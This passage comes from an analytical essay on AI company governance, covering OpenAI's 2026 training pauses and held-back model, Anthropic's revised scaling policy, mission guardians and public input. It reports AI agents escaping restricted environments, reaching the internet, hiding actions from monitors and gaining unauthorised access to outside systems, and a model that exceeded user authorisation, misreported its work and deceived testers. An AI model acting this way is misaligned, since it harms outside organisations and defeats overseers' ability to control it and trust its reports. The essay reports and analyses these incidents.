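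OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. If a monitor stops Astra while it is updating a bank's payment software, for example, the bank may take its business elsewhere. The safeguards mainly protect people who aren't OpenAI's customers, such as patients at a hospital that criminals would otherwise have attacked. This makes the restrictions better evidence of concern for outsiders than a pause to repair OpenAI's own systems. But OpenAI could also expect lawsuits if its model helped to shut down a hospital.

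The decision to release Astra at all, less than four weeks after OpenAI's first public warning about it, was less clearly cautious. The company based its decision largely on its own tests. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

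The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result from a different test. It found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be true, because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. Together they show why a board should not rely only on tests designed by the company's staff. OpenAI's directors could in good faith have approved the release or asked for another month, and *Path to Astra* does not record what they thought.

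### The September pause

On 20 September a research model meant to work offline used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. This was much slower than the 30-minute rule allowed, unless the alert had a lower priority.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company says in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that it resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit"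 while hiding from its monitors.

The pause halted work even on models that played no part in the incident, and it exposed weaknesses that the company had not known about. But here too, security alone would be enough to explain the decision. A flaw that lets an agent escape may also let a thief steal OpenAI's models, which are among the most valuable things it owns. The company also had to consider its liability. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

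OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September but did not announce until 23 October that training had resumed. For three weeks, anyone relying on its announcements might have believed that the most advanced work was still on hold. On 22 October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

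### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. It had expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026).

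Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. For example, a user might ask an assistant to sort a company's files, including one in a locked folder. A lazy model would skip that file, while a persistent one may get around the lock and finish the job without mentioning how. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by holding the model back.

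The cost is hard to estimate because the decision may not be final. Cyprus Mail wrote that OpenAI had "scrapped" the release, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described something closer to a postponement. OpenAI could afford to wait because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz called that model impressive and thought Anthropic had struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI. The same decision would have been much harder for a company losing customers to a better model.

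Business reasons alone could explain the decision, because few companies want to buy an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. Unlike the limits on Astra's hacking abilities, this delay mainly protected OpenAI's own customers, although an agent that ignores its limits can also harm other people.

David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety team who had led its work on transparency, resigned in early October. He explained in an essay for *The Atlantic* that he thought the company was still moving too fast. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he considered too dangerous for more capable models. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI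 replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's criticism fits the order of events. OpenAI paused training after its models had already escaped. The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra was different because testers found the problem before customers did.

### The safety committee's part

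The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release, so it would be the natural body to make some of these decisions. But OpenAI mentioned neither the committee nor the board in its posts of 18 August and 1 September, and wrote throughout that "we" had paused, delayed or restarted. Those who explained its decisions to the press were mainly executives and senior staff, such as Altman, Jain and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman is also a director, which makes it harder to tell an executive's decision from the board's.

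The committee may still have been involved. Its chair, Zico Kolter, said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that it could ask the company to delay a release until particular risks had been dealt with. He would not say whether it had ever done so, citing confidentiality. Months later he testified at the Musk trial that it had formally requested a delay twice, so it may already have done so when he declined to answer.

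The trial ended in May 2026, so neither request can have been part of the decisions OpenAI made from August onwards. Kolter also said nobody had resisted the requests. This could mean that OpenAI's executives respect the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays they were willing to accept. Outsiders would need to know about at least one disagreement to tell which explanation is right.

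Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release, so he had no vote on it. He wrote that day that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the risk of losing control of AI. He also listed slowing development, where necessary, as something a developer could do by itself. Within three weeks OpenAI had paused training and held back a model. An escaped agent and a failed set of tests explain both decisions without his influence, although the timing suggests he may have had some.

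If OpenAI kept to its 2025 terms with the attorneys general, the committee presumably had some say in Astra's release. The attorneys general can ask what the committee did, but the public can only infer it. The public therefore knows little more than it did when Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could be just words on paper.

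### The promise Anthropic dropped

At Anthropic, the board's clearest role was in a decision that weakened the company's promises. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports.

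The change took effect the same day Pete Hegseth gave Amodei an ultimatum over military contracts. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the armed forces could use Claude, which is a separate issue from how safely Anthropic builds it.

The argument for the new rule is that stopping alone may achieve little. If Anthropic pauses for six months while its competitors carry on, companies that may be less careful will still release equally dangerous models, and Anthropic will lose customers, researchers and influence over its competitors' behaviour. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it defended its restructuring. Withdrawing a promise can also be more honest than keeping one on paper that the company no longer expects to honour.

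But a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, and the new rule removes the promise in that situation. A company with a long lead can stop for three months and still be ahead, while one in a close race is under more pressure to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. If every developer adopts the same rule and several are roughly level, none of them has to stop. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

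That title turned out too gloomy, since OpenAI paused twice within the next eight months while competing closely with Anthropic. The pauses weaken the claim that rivals will always carry on but don't refute it, because OpenAI was responding to its own accidents and stopped for only a couple of weeks each time. Neither pause shows that OpenAI would wait for Anthropic.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could object to a change but could not block it. If the directors ignored their objections, the trustees could respond only by choosing different directors later. Unlike a vote, a consultation also need not leave a record of who supported or opposed the change.

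The directors may have approved the change because they believed humanity would be worse off if Anthropic fell behind. They may also have wanted to protect a company that was growing very fast and would publish a prospectus to sell its shares eight months later. The argument about competitors supports both aims equally, so the decision is weak evidence of which mattered more to them.

### What Anthropic paused anyway

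Anthropic still paused some work that summer, even though the old pledge no longer required it to. In July it disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. It reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

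Two weeks before that post, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Both companies suspended particular activities and continued others, so they differed less than Axios suggested when it described a reversal of roles, with OpenAI stopping and Anthropic arguing that it did not have to. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had just learned that its models had entered other people's computers, and it would have needed to fix its tests whatever its mission was.

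Anthropic's prospectus gives investors little reason to expect larger sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, its main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Christiano, one of the first members of Anthropic's trust, thinks this process could cause people to lose control permanently. A prospectus is a sales document that lawyers have checked, so it may understate what Anthropic's directors would give up for safety. But the directors will have to explain any long pause to shareholders who bought on those terms.

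### Meta's delay

Meta has no charity or trust above its board, but it delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down together. He used it to argue that companies can be trusted to handle safety themselves, so he had a reason to make it sound significant.

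Meta also had a strong commercial reason to be careful. After its costly August agreement over children's safety, it could expect little sympathy if a new product caused harm.

If a company without a mission guardian, such as Meta, can delay a model, then a delay at OpenAI does not by itself show that its guardian works. The guardian might still make delays longer or more frequent, or insist on them when executives object. A few decisions at three companies are not enough to tell whether it does any of these things.

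### Caution, cause and motive

It is easy to confuse three claims about these cases: that the company acted cautiously, that its board made it do so, and that the board acted for humanity's sake. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. In the table, "not established" means the published evidence does not settle the question.

| Decision | Did the company act cautiously? | Did the board or its guardian cause it? | Was it for humanity's sake? |
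|---|---|---|---|
| Delays Kolter's committee requested before May 2026 | Yes | Yes, on his testimony | Not established |
| OpenAI's August pause and hold on its largest run | Yes | Not established | Not established; security and legal risk also fit |
| Staged release of GPT-6 Astra | Partly | Not established | Some support, since the limits protect outsiders |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes | Not established | Not established; security and legal risk also fit |
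| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Not established | Not established; customers' trust also fits |
| Anthropic's revised policy | No, it dropped a safeguard | Its rules required the board's approval | Disputed |
| Anthropic's summer pauses | Yes | Not established | Not established; legal risk and reputation also fit |
| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Yes, on its own account | Not established, and it has no guardian | Not established; reputation also fits |

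The first column probably makes companies look better than it should, because they announce their delays but have no reason to announce that they considered one and decided against it. A fair count would include every case where staff asked for more time and did not get it.

The second column might look different if OpenAI published the committee's decisions with a date and a short reason, even months later. Much of the committee's work involves security flaws that it cannot safely describe until they are fixed, but it could still say that it had asked for a delay, how long the delay lasted and whether the executives had agreed.

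Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, because caution often serves both the company and the public. It would be clearer if the harm fell on people who could neither sue nor take their business elsewhere, the delay cost a lot of money, and the directors insisted on it against the executives' advice. The restrictions on Astra partly meet the first condition. Kolter's two requests are the only delays publicly known to have come from directors, and he did not say enough about them to show whom they protected.

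## How a board should weigh humanity, owners and governments

When staff or a safety committee ask a board to delay a model, the directors have to decide whether the delay is worth the losses it would cause, which depends on whose losses they count.

Suppose engineers want three more months to test a model. The delay would cost the company $3 billion, and the engineers estimate that it would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A disaster would cost the company's owners $1 trillion, roughly what investors thought OpenAI or Anthropic was worth in 2026. It would cost the world, including the owners, $10 trillion. In expectation (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability), the delay saves the owners $1 billion and the world $10 billion. The owners should therefore refuse to pay $3 billion for the delay, even though humanity should want them to.

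The two answers differ because limited liability caps the owners' losses at what they have invested, and other people bear the rest of the damage. On these figures, the delay is worthwhile for the owners only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.3 points, but for the world a cut of 0.03 points is enough. A director needs to decide whom she serves only when the reduction falls between those two numbers, as it does here.

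### Serving the owners within the law

The best-known argument for refusing the delay is economist Milton Friedman's in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He held that executives work for a company's owners and should do what the owners want, which usually means making as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is spending other people's money. Friedman compared this to a tax, because the executive decides who pays, how much, and what the money is for. Voters and courts control how governments tax, whereas shareholders choose executives to run a business, so he argued that a political process should select executives if they are going to act like civil servants.

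Friedman championed free markets, yet his objection is close to what Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei 55 years later, which was who had elected him. Friedman also doubted that executives would be good at public policy, since someone who knows how to sell a product doesn't necessarily know how to stop inflation. AI companies have a better answer to this second point, because their staff often know more about a new model's dangers than any official does.

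Friedman's theory does not clearly require OpenAI's directors to refuse the delay, because he made an exception for corporations set up for a charitable purpose, such as hospitals. He thought their managers should provide the service rather than seek profit. OpenAI began as a charity. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), reports that OpenAI's for-profit arm used to advise investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors who accept such terms can hardly complain that the directors are taxing them. But their consent only allows the directors to give up the investors' money, not to decide what is good for everyone else.

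Friedman's division of labour works best when the law makes companies pay for the harm they do. In the example, no court could make the owners pay for the other $9 trillion of damage, because the company would have nothing left. Friedman told people who found politics too slow that they had failed to persuade a majority and should not get their way by other means. His answer works well for inflation, which voters can argue over for years, but poorly for a danger that engineers found last week and nobody outside the company has heard of. His appeal to ethical custom may also favour the delay, since most people would think it wrong to run a one-in-a-thousand risk of mass death to save $3 billion.

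### Balancing everyone's interests

Stakeholder theory holds that directors should serve everyone with a stake in the company. In *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, Zingales traces the dispute between this view and the view that directors should serve shareholders to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd debated it in the *Harvard Law Review*. In his influential 1984 version of the theory, R. Edward Freeman defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect, or is affected by, an organisation's pursuit of its purpose.

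Supporters can point out that laws and contracts never cover every possible harm, and that a company's leaders are often the first to learn of one. They can also point to early American lawyers, who regarded limited liability as an extraordinary privilege that only a public benefit could justify. Before 1800, more than three-quarters of corporate charters went to public services such as water supply and canals. If the public lets owners cap their losses, it seems fair to ask directors to consider the people who bear the rest of those losses.

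A director who accepts this will count the full $10 trillion. But the theory gives her no way to weigh a patient's wish for a quick release against a clerk's fear of losing his job, and at an AI company Freeman's definition covers nearly everyone alive, so she must use her own judgement. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, examine how corporate leaders use such discretion. Both legal scholars say they want better protection for workers, customers and the environment, but they conclude that directors have little reason to provide it beyond what helps shareholders, because directors' pay and careers depend on shareholders.

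Bebchuk and Tallarita's best evidence concerns company sales. In the 1980s and 1990s, most American states passed laws that let directors consider employees, suppliers and communities when selling a company. With Kobi Kastiel, they examined more than 100 sales under these laws. The companies' leaders bargained for gains for shareholders and themselves but generally obtained nothing for anybody else, even though they had legal permission to help others and a buyer ready to pay. But a sale is an unusual moment, because leaders who expect to leave soon need their employees' goodwill less than leaders who expect to stay.

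*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) counts 181 chief executives who signed a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, endorsing the idea that companies should serve all their constituencies. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies whether their boards had approved. Board Agenda's *US stakeholderism study finds evidence in short supply* (2020) reports that, of the 48 that replied, one said it had consulted its board first and 47 indicated that their boards had played no part. Most of the signatories' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. The survey is weaker evidence than the sales, because most companies did not answer it, and a chief executive who thought the company already treated people well might have seen no need for a board vote. But Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement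 mostly for show says study* (2021) reports that a follow-up study by the same pair also found no meaningful commitment behind the statement.

Bebchuk and Tallarita extend their conclusion to benefit corporations, and expect a public purpose in a company's charter to achieve little by itself. Presenting the research, Bebchuk said the alternative was to change basic structures, including shareholders' power to choose directors, which he thought would be quite costly. OpenAI and Anthropic have made that change, so the study gives a reason to doubt that benefit corporation status alone will achieve much, but doesn't show that their guardians will fail. The study also warns, more directly relevant to these companies, that people who believe corporate leaders will protect the public may stop demanding laws that would. Mark Zuckerberg encouraged that belief when he talked about Meta's delay.

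### Letting a guardian override investors

The companies' own case for mission guardians follows from the example. If the owners refuse a delay that humanity needs, someone who does not answer to them must be able to insist on it.

Critics who worry about amoral drift expect a guardian to do too little, but Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter think a guardian may also do too much. Investors can tie an executive's pay to the share price, but nobody can tie a guardian's pay to the good of humanity, because nobody can measure it. If guardians choose their own successors, nobody outside the group can dismiss them either. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals". They know of only three companies that have combined them with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission, and these are OpenAI, Anthropic and an ice cream maker.

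### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and ran it for both profit and social causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board to protect Ben & Jerry's values. Nine of the eleven directors were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors. They looked after the company's social mission, charitable giving and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

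For two decades the two sides kept their quarrels private. The directors said they once stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would devastate the local economy.

In July 2021, the directors of Ben & Jerry's, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided that the company should not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. They objected to sales in the territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. The licensee, Avi Zinger, could not simply stop selling there, because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live. Unilever opposed the decision. The chief executive it had appointed added a line to the public announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel, and the directors told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

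At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its shares. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, although it also published disappointing results at about that time. Zinger, whose licence the directors had tried to end, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

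The directors sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors. The limit removed Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and in early 2026 the former directors were asking a court to let them challenge the changes.

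### From ice cream to AI

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, after which some of its most cautious researchers left to start competitors. When Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to people with money at stake would have caused either crisis.

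The director's answer to Kwon was more reasonable than it sounds, because humanity would be better off without a company that was about to cause a disaster. But closing OpenAI would have removed any danger only if its staff had stopped work, and they were preparing to continue at Microsoft.

Ben & Jerry's is an imperfect comparison for OpenAI. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's could not direct its money or staff, so Unilever could work around them, while OpenAI's directors had full legal control and still lost. Fried and Reiter also argue that the Israeli decision went beyond the ice cream company's historical mission, which concerned matters such as sustainability and farming. Safety, by contrast, was central to OpenAI's purpose. This only partly helps OpenAI, because "all of humanity" is a far vaguer instruction than a list of farming policies, and future guardians could interpret it even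 more broadly.

Whether the guardians defeated their own aims depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Ben & Jerry's would still have been on sale in Israel, as it had been since the late 1980s, and Altman would still have been running OpenAI. The Ben & Jerry's directors also got Unilever to promise $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups, and later $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers, although they accuse it of not keeping its word. OpenAI's investors came close to losing everything, but the company's value soon recovered. The lasting damage was that OpenAI lost cautious people, which is a serious setback for a board that wanted more caution.

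Fried and Reiter accept that two crises are too few to show how often guardians fail. They don't expect another revolt at OpenAI soon, because its new directors were presumably picked to behave differently, but they think the risk will grow as the guardians and the political climate change. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, nobody expected the ice cream maker's board to fight its owner over Israel. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

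Their main recommendation is a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors remove the guardians. They credit Anthropic with having one and expect it to restrain trustees who might otherwise act unreasonably. They doubt investors would use it when humanity was truly in danger, partly because investors would fear public anger.

The delay example suggests less confidence in the kill switch. A guardian who orders the three-month delay acts reasonably for humanity, but the delay costs the owners an expected $2 billion, so they have a good reason to remove her. The kill switch would therefore give the final decision to the people whose interests the guardian exists to override. Fried and Reiter admit that it makes guardians less able to protect society, and say they don't know whether society would be better off without this check on OpenAI's guardians. Their paper is more persuasive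 as advice to investors than as advice to the public. Its account of Anthropic's kill switch also predates the company's prospectus, which appears to have changed who can use the switch.

A better check would let someone remove guardians for acting outside their mission or in bad faith, but not for costing investors money. Courts and attorneys general already do something similar for charities.

### Doubtful odds and careless rivals

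No engineer can know that a delay will cut the risk by 0.1 points. Suppose three experts estimate the reduction at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point. If the directors use the middle figure, the owners should still refuse. If they use the average, 0.37 points, the delay saves the owners $3.7 billion, so even they should accept it. If the lowest estimate is right, the delay saves the whole world only $1 billion, less than the $3 billion it costs.

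Directors who want to release the model can therefore dismiss the highest estimate as speculation, and those who want to wait can insist on using it, without either side saying anything false. A board can limit this by deciding how to combine the estimates before seeing them. It should also ask what it would learn in the three months. Tests that could change the decision are worth running even when the odds are unclear, but waiting without learning or fixing anything only postpones the risk.

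A rival that does not delay makes the choice harder. Suppose some customers move to a less careful company, and their business raises the chance of a disaster there by 0.05 points. The delay still cuts the total risk by 0.05 points, which saves the world $5 billion. But if the risk at the rival rises by 0.12 points, the delay has made a disaster more likely. Fried and Reiter similarly say that one or two companies with guardians will do little good if others rush to take up the projects those companies abandon.

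The decision depends on the size of that effect, and the directors estimating it work for the company that would lose $3 billion by waiting. The claim that someone else will do it is sometimes true, but each company in a race would like to believe it. The directors should therefore have to say which rival would gain, how soon, and why its model would be more dangerous than their own.

### Does commercial success serve humanity?

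OpenAI's argument that commercial success advances its mission rests partly on the Foundation's grants, but revenue can also pay for safety research, and popular products can spread AI's benefits. Both links are plausible, since a bankrupt laboratory could not protect anyone and a useful medical model helps more people if more hospitals can afford it.

The argument works well at some companies. A charitable trust controls the Hershey chocolate company and uses the income to support a school, so higher profits help its pupils. Fried and Reiter contrast this with OpenAI, whose charity exists to make sure that AGI itself benefits people. A dangerous product can defeat that purpose even if it is profitable.

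The size of the benefit matters too. Suppose the board refuses the three-month delay and says the $3 billion saved will help fund safety. If 2% of the money goes to safety research, that $60 million must reduce the risk by as much as the delay would have. It might, but the board should have to explain how.

Sales figures can't show that a product is doing good, because they include harmful uses as well as helpful ones. Ebrahim, who thinks OpenAI now puts profit above safety, points to lawsuits in which plaintiffs allege that its products psychologically manipulated people and caused wrongful deaths. Those claims are unproven, but a company that counts every user as a beneficiary has no way of noticing if they are true.

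The argument that commercial success serves humanity can't be tested if the company treats rising revenue as proof that the mission is succeeding and falling revenue as proof that it needs more money. The board could avoid this by saying in advance what would count as evidence against the argument. It might promise that safety work will receive at least a fixed share of computing power as revenue grows, or name the test results that would stop a profitable release. If the share then fell, or the company went ahead with the release despite such results, outsiders would know that commercial success had not served humanity in the way the company promised.

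### Leaving the limits to elected governments

Friedman wanted companies to make money and governments to set the rules. Bebchuk and Tallarita, who worry much more about the harm companies do, also want laws, regulations and taxes rather than promises from directors. They agree because an elected government, unlike a board, is chosen by voters and can bind every company at once.

A law that binds every company can change what owners want. Suppose half of the $3 billion cost of the delay is business that would go to a rival, and a disaster at either company would ruin both because governments would shut the industry down. If a law makes both companies wait, neither takes the other's customers, and the cost to each falls to $1.5 billion. The total risk falls by 0.2 points, which is worth $2 billion to each company's owners. Owners who care only about money should therefore support the law,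 even though they should refuse to delay alone.

But governments have serious weaknesses as guardians of humanity. They often know less than the companies, they act slowly, and they answer to their own citizens rather than to everyone a model might harm. They can also want AI to be less restricted, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms. Companies also try to shape the rules that bind them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, discussed this with The Verge the day after the November 2026 midterm elections. According to Infobae, she said the industry's spending against candidates who talked about regulating AI had not worked very well. She also thought congressional advisers understood AI better than people give them credit for.

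Directors should treat the law as a minimum. Where a law addresses a danger, they should obey it and defer to the legislature's judgement, except perhaps to be more careful than it requires. Where no law does, they have to use their own judgement, and in decisions about severe harm to outsiders they should count the world's losses rather than the owners'. The mission-only rule in OpenAI Group's certificate is already a step in that direction. In pricing, hiring and most other business decisions, directors can reasonably give the owners' interests much more weight, because customers and staff can usually go elsewhere.

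### Relying on one trusted person

Each of these approaches would be easier if the person in charge were wise and honest, but Toner told The Verge that we are in quite bad shape if our hopes for the future depend on a single person being trustworthy. She was asked about Altman, but her argument applies equally to an executive she would trust. She called for different structures and for more people with more varied perspectives to take part. She also said she would "of course" vote to dismiss Altman again, so she has a personal interest in the view that boards should stand up to chief executives.

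Extra reviewers help only if they can judge for themselves. Suppose three people review each release, any of them can stop it, and each would spot a dangerous one half the time. If they judge independently, all three will miss the danger only one time in eight. If they all rely on the chief executive's summary, they may all miss it half the time, about as often as a single reviewer would.

Fried and Reiter's worry about guardians who do too much also applies here. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe release in ten, three independent reviewers will hold up about 27% of safe releases, which is too many for routine updates. But in the example, a mistaken three-month delay costs $3 billion and a missed disaster costs $10 trillion, so the extra reviewers may well be worth the delays for the few models that could cause such a disaster.

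## Ways to give the public a say

Extra reviewers are most useful when they don't depend on the chief executive for their facts, and some could come from outside the company. Proposals for involving the public offer either power, such as a vote on who joins the board, or information, such as a report on how a company tests its models. Information can lead to power, because a voter who reads the report may demand a new law. But a company can publish a great deal without letting anyone change its decisions.

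### Letting workers elect directors

In Germany, employees of companies with more than 500 workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, though the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, breaks ties.

The best evidence of what such directors change comes from Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining. They compared stock corporations founded before and after the law changed in 1994 and found no effect on wages. They also looked at limited liability companies founded in the same years, whose rules had not changed, to check that the later corporations weren't different for some other reason.

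Companies with worker directors invested more, although many economists had expected owners to invest less for fear that workers would demand the returns. These companies also outsourced less work, with no clear effect on profits.

This should ease the fear that worker directors would scare investors away from an AI company, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The German companies' workers lived mainly on wages, while many AI researchers own valuable shares. German workers also have works councils and strong unions, so a board seat may add less to their influence than it would for workers in California. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, so a director they had elected would probably have voted to keep him.

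Worker directors might still help the board learn about problems inside the company. An engineer who thinks a safety test is badly designed could tell a director she had helped to elect, without going through her manager. This would make the board more accountable to employees, a few thousand people with unusual jobs and a stake in the company, but it would give no say to outsiders such as a translator in Lagos.

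### Users and public officials

A company could let its users choose a director. Facebook tried something similar in 2009, when it promised to obey a user vote on changes to its policies if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, 88% of them against changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout fell far short of the roughly 300 million votes needed, and the company went ahead with the changes.

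OpenAI would have the same trouble if ChatGPT's users elected a director. Without a minimum turnout, a small organised group could choose the winner, but if there were a minimum, the vote might never reach it. Users would have some power to authorise the director and hold them to account. But they may want a cheaper model with fewer restrictions, which could harm people who may never have used it, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals use it to attack.

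A public body could appoint a director instead. The German state of Lower Saxony owns a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares and has two seats on its supervisory board, where workers' representatives hold half the seats. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. Neither the state's politicians nor the workers' representatives had stopped the cheating. They may not have known about it, and both had reason to care about jobs at Volkswagen's factories.

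Voters would indirectly authorise a director appointed by their government, and could punish that government at the next election. But if the Trump administration had controlled a seat on Anthropic's board in February 2026, it might have used the seat to press for the military contract that Dario Amodei refused. It would be safer for an independent public body to appoint the director, though somebody would have to choose the body's members, and foreigners would still have no say in that choice.

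### Citizens drawn by lot

A single citizen drawn by lot would probably struggle as a director, because she would have little time to learn the business and the other directors could easily outvote her every time. A larger group, usually called a citizens' assembly, can hear experts for several weekends before making a recommendation. Ireland convened 99 citizens and a judge in 2016 to consider abortion, among other questions. They recommended a much more liberal law, and about two-thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in a 2018 referendum.

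The Irish assembly had influence because parliament and then the voters took up its advice. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 randomly chosen citizens "without filter", but later rejected or weakened many of them.

An assembly would improve descriptive representation the most. If a fair lottery picked 100 people from everyone alive, about 19 would be African, 18 Indian, 17 Chinese and 4 American. Of the 21 people who govern OpenAI and Anthropic, 19 work mainly in the United States. A worldwide lottery would be expensive, and some governments might punish citizens who spoke freely, but even a rough version would resemble humanity far more closely than any existing AI board does.

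A citizens' assembly would be too slow to decide whether to release a model the next day, but it could decide less urgent questions, such as how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk. A board could then apply the answer. The organisers would have a lot of influence because they choose the experts and word the question. If they asked "How should we release this model safely?", they would already be assuming that the company should release it.

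An assembly could also nominate directors. Because the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, they could promise two seats to an assembly's nominees without asking investors. Either group could later break an informal promise, so the company would need to write it into binding rules. This would be a modest step towards authorisation, but a bigger one than the companies' experiments with public input so far.

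### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. The winners tried methods such as online deliberation and interviews conducted by chatbots, and reported that people's views often changed and that people with poor internet access were hard to include. OpenAI had said from the start that the experiments would not bind it. Two years later it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and found that they mostly agreed with its written rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI chose which changes to accept and revised some of the rules.

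Anthropic ran its own experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains Claude partly by having the model judge its own answers against a set of written principles, called a constitution. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans voted on possible principles and suggested their own, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

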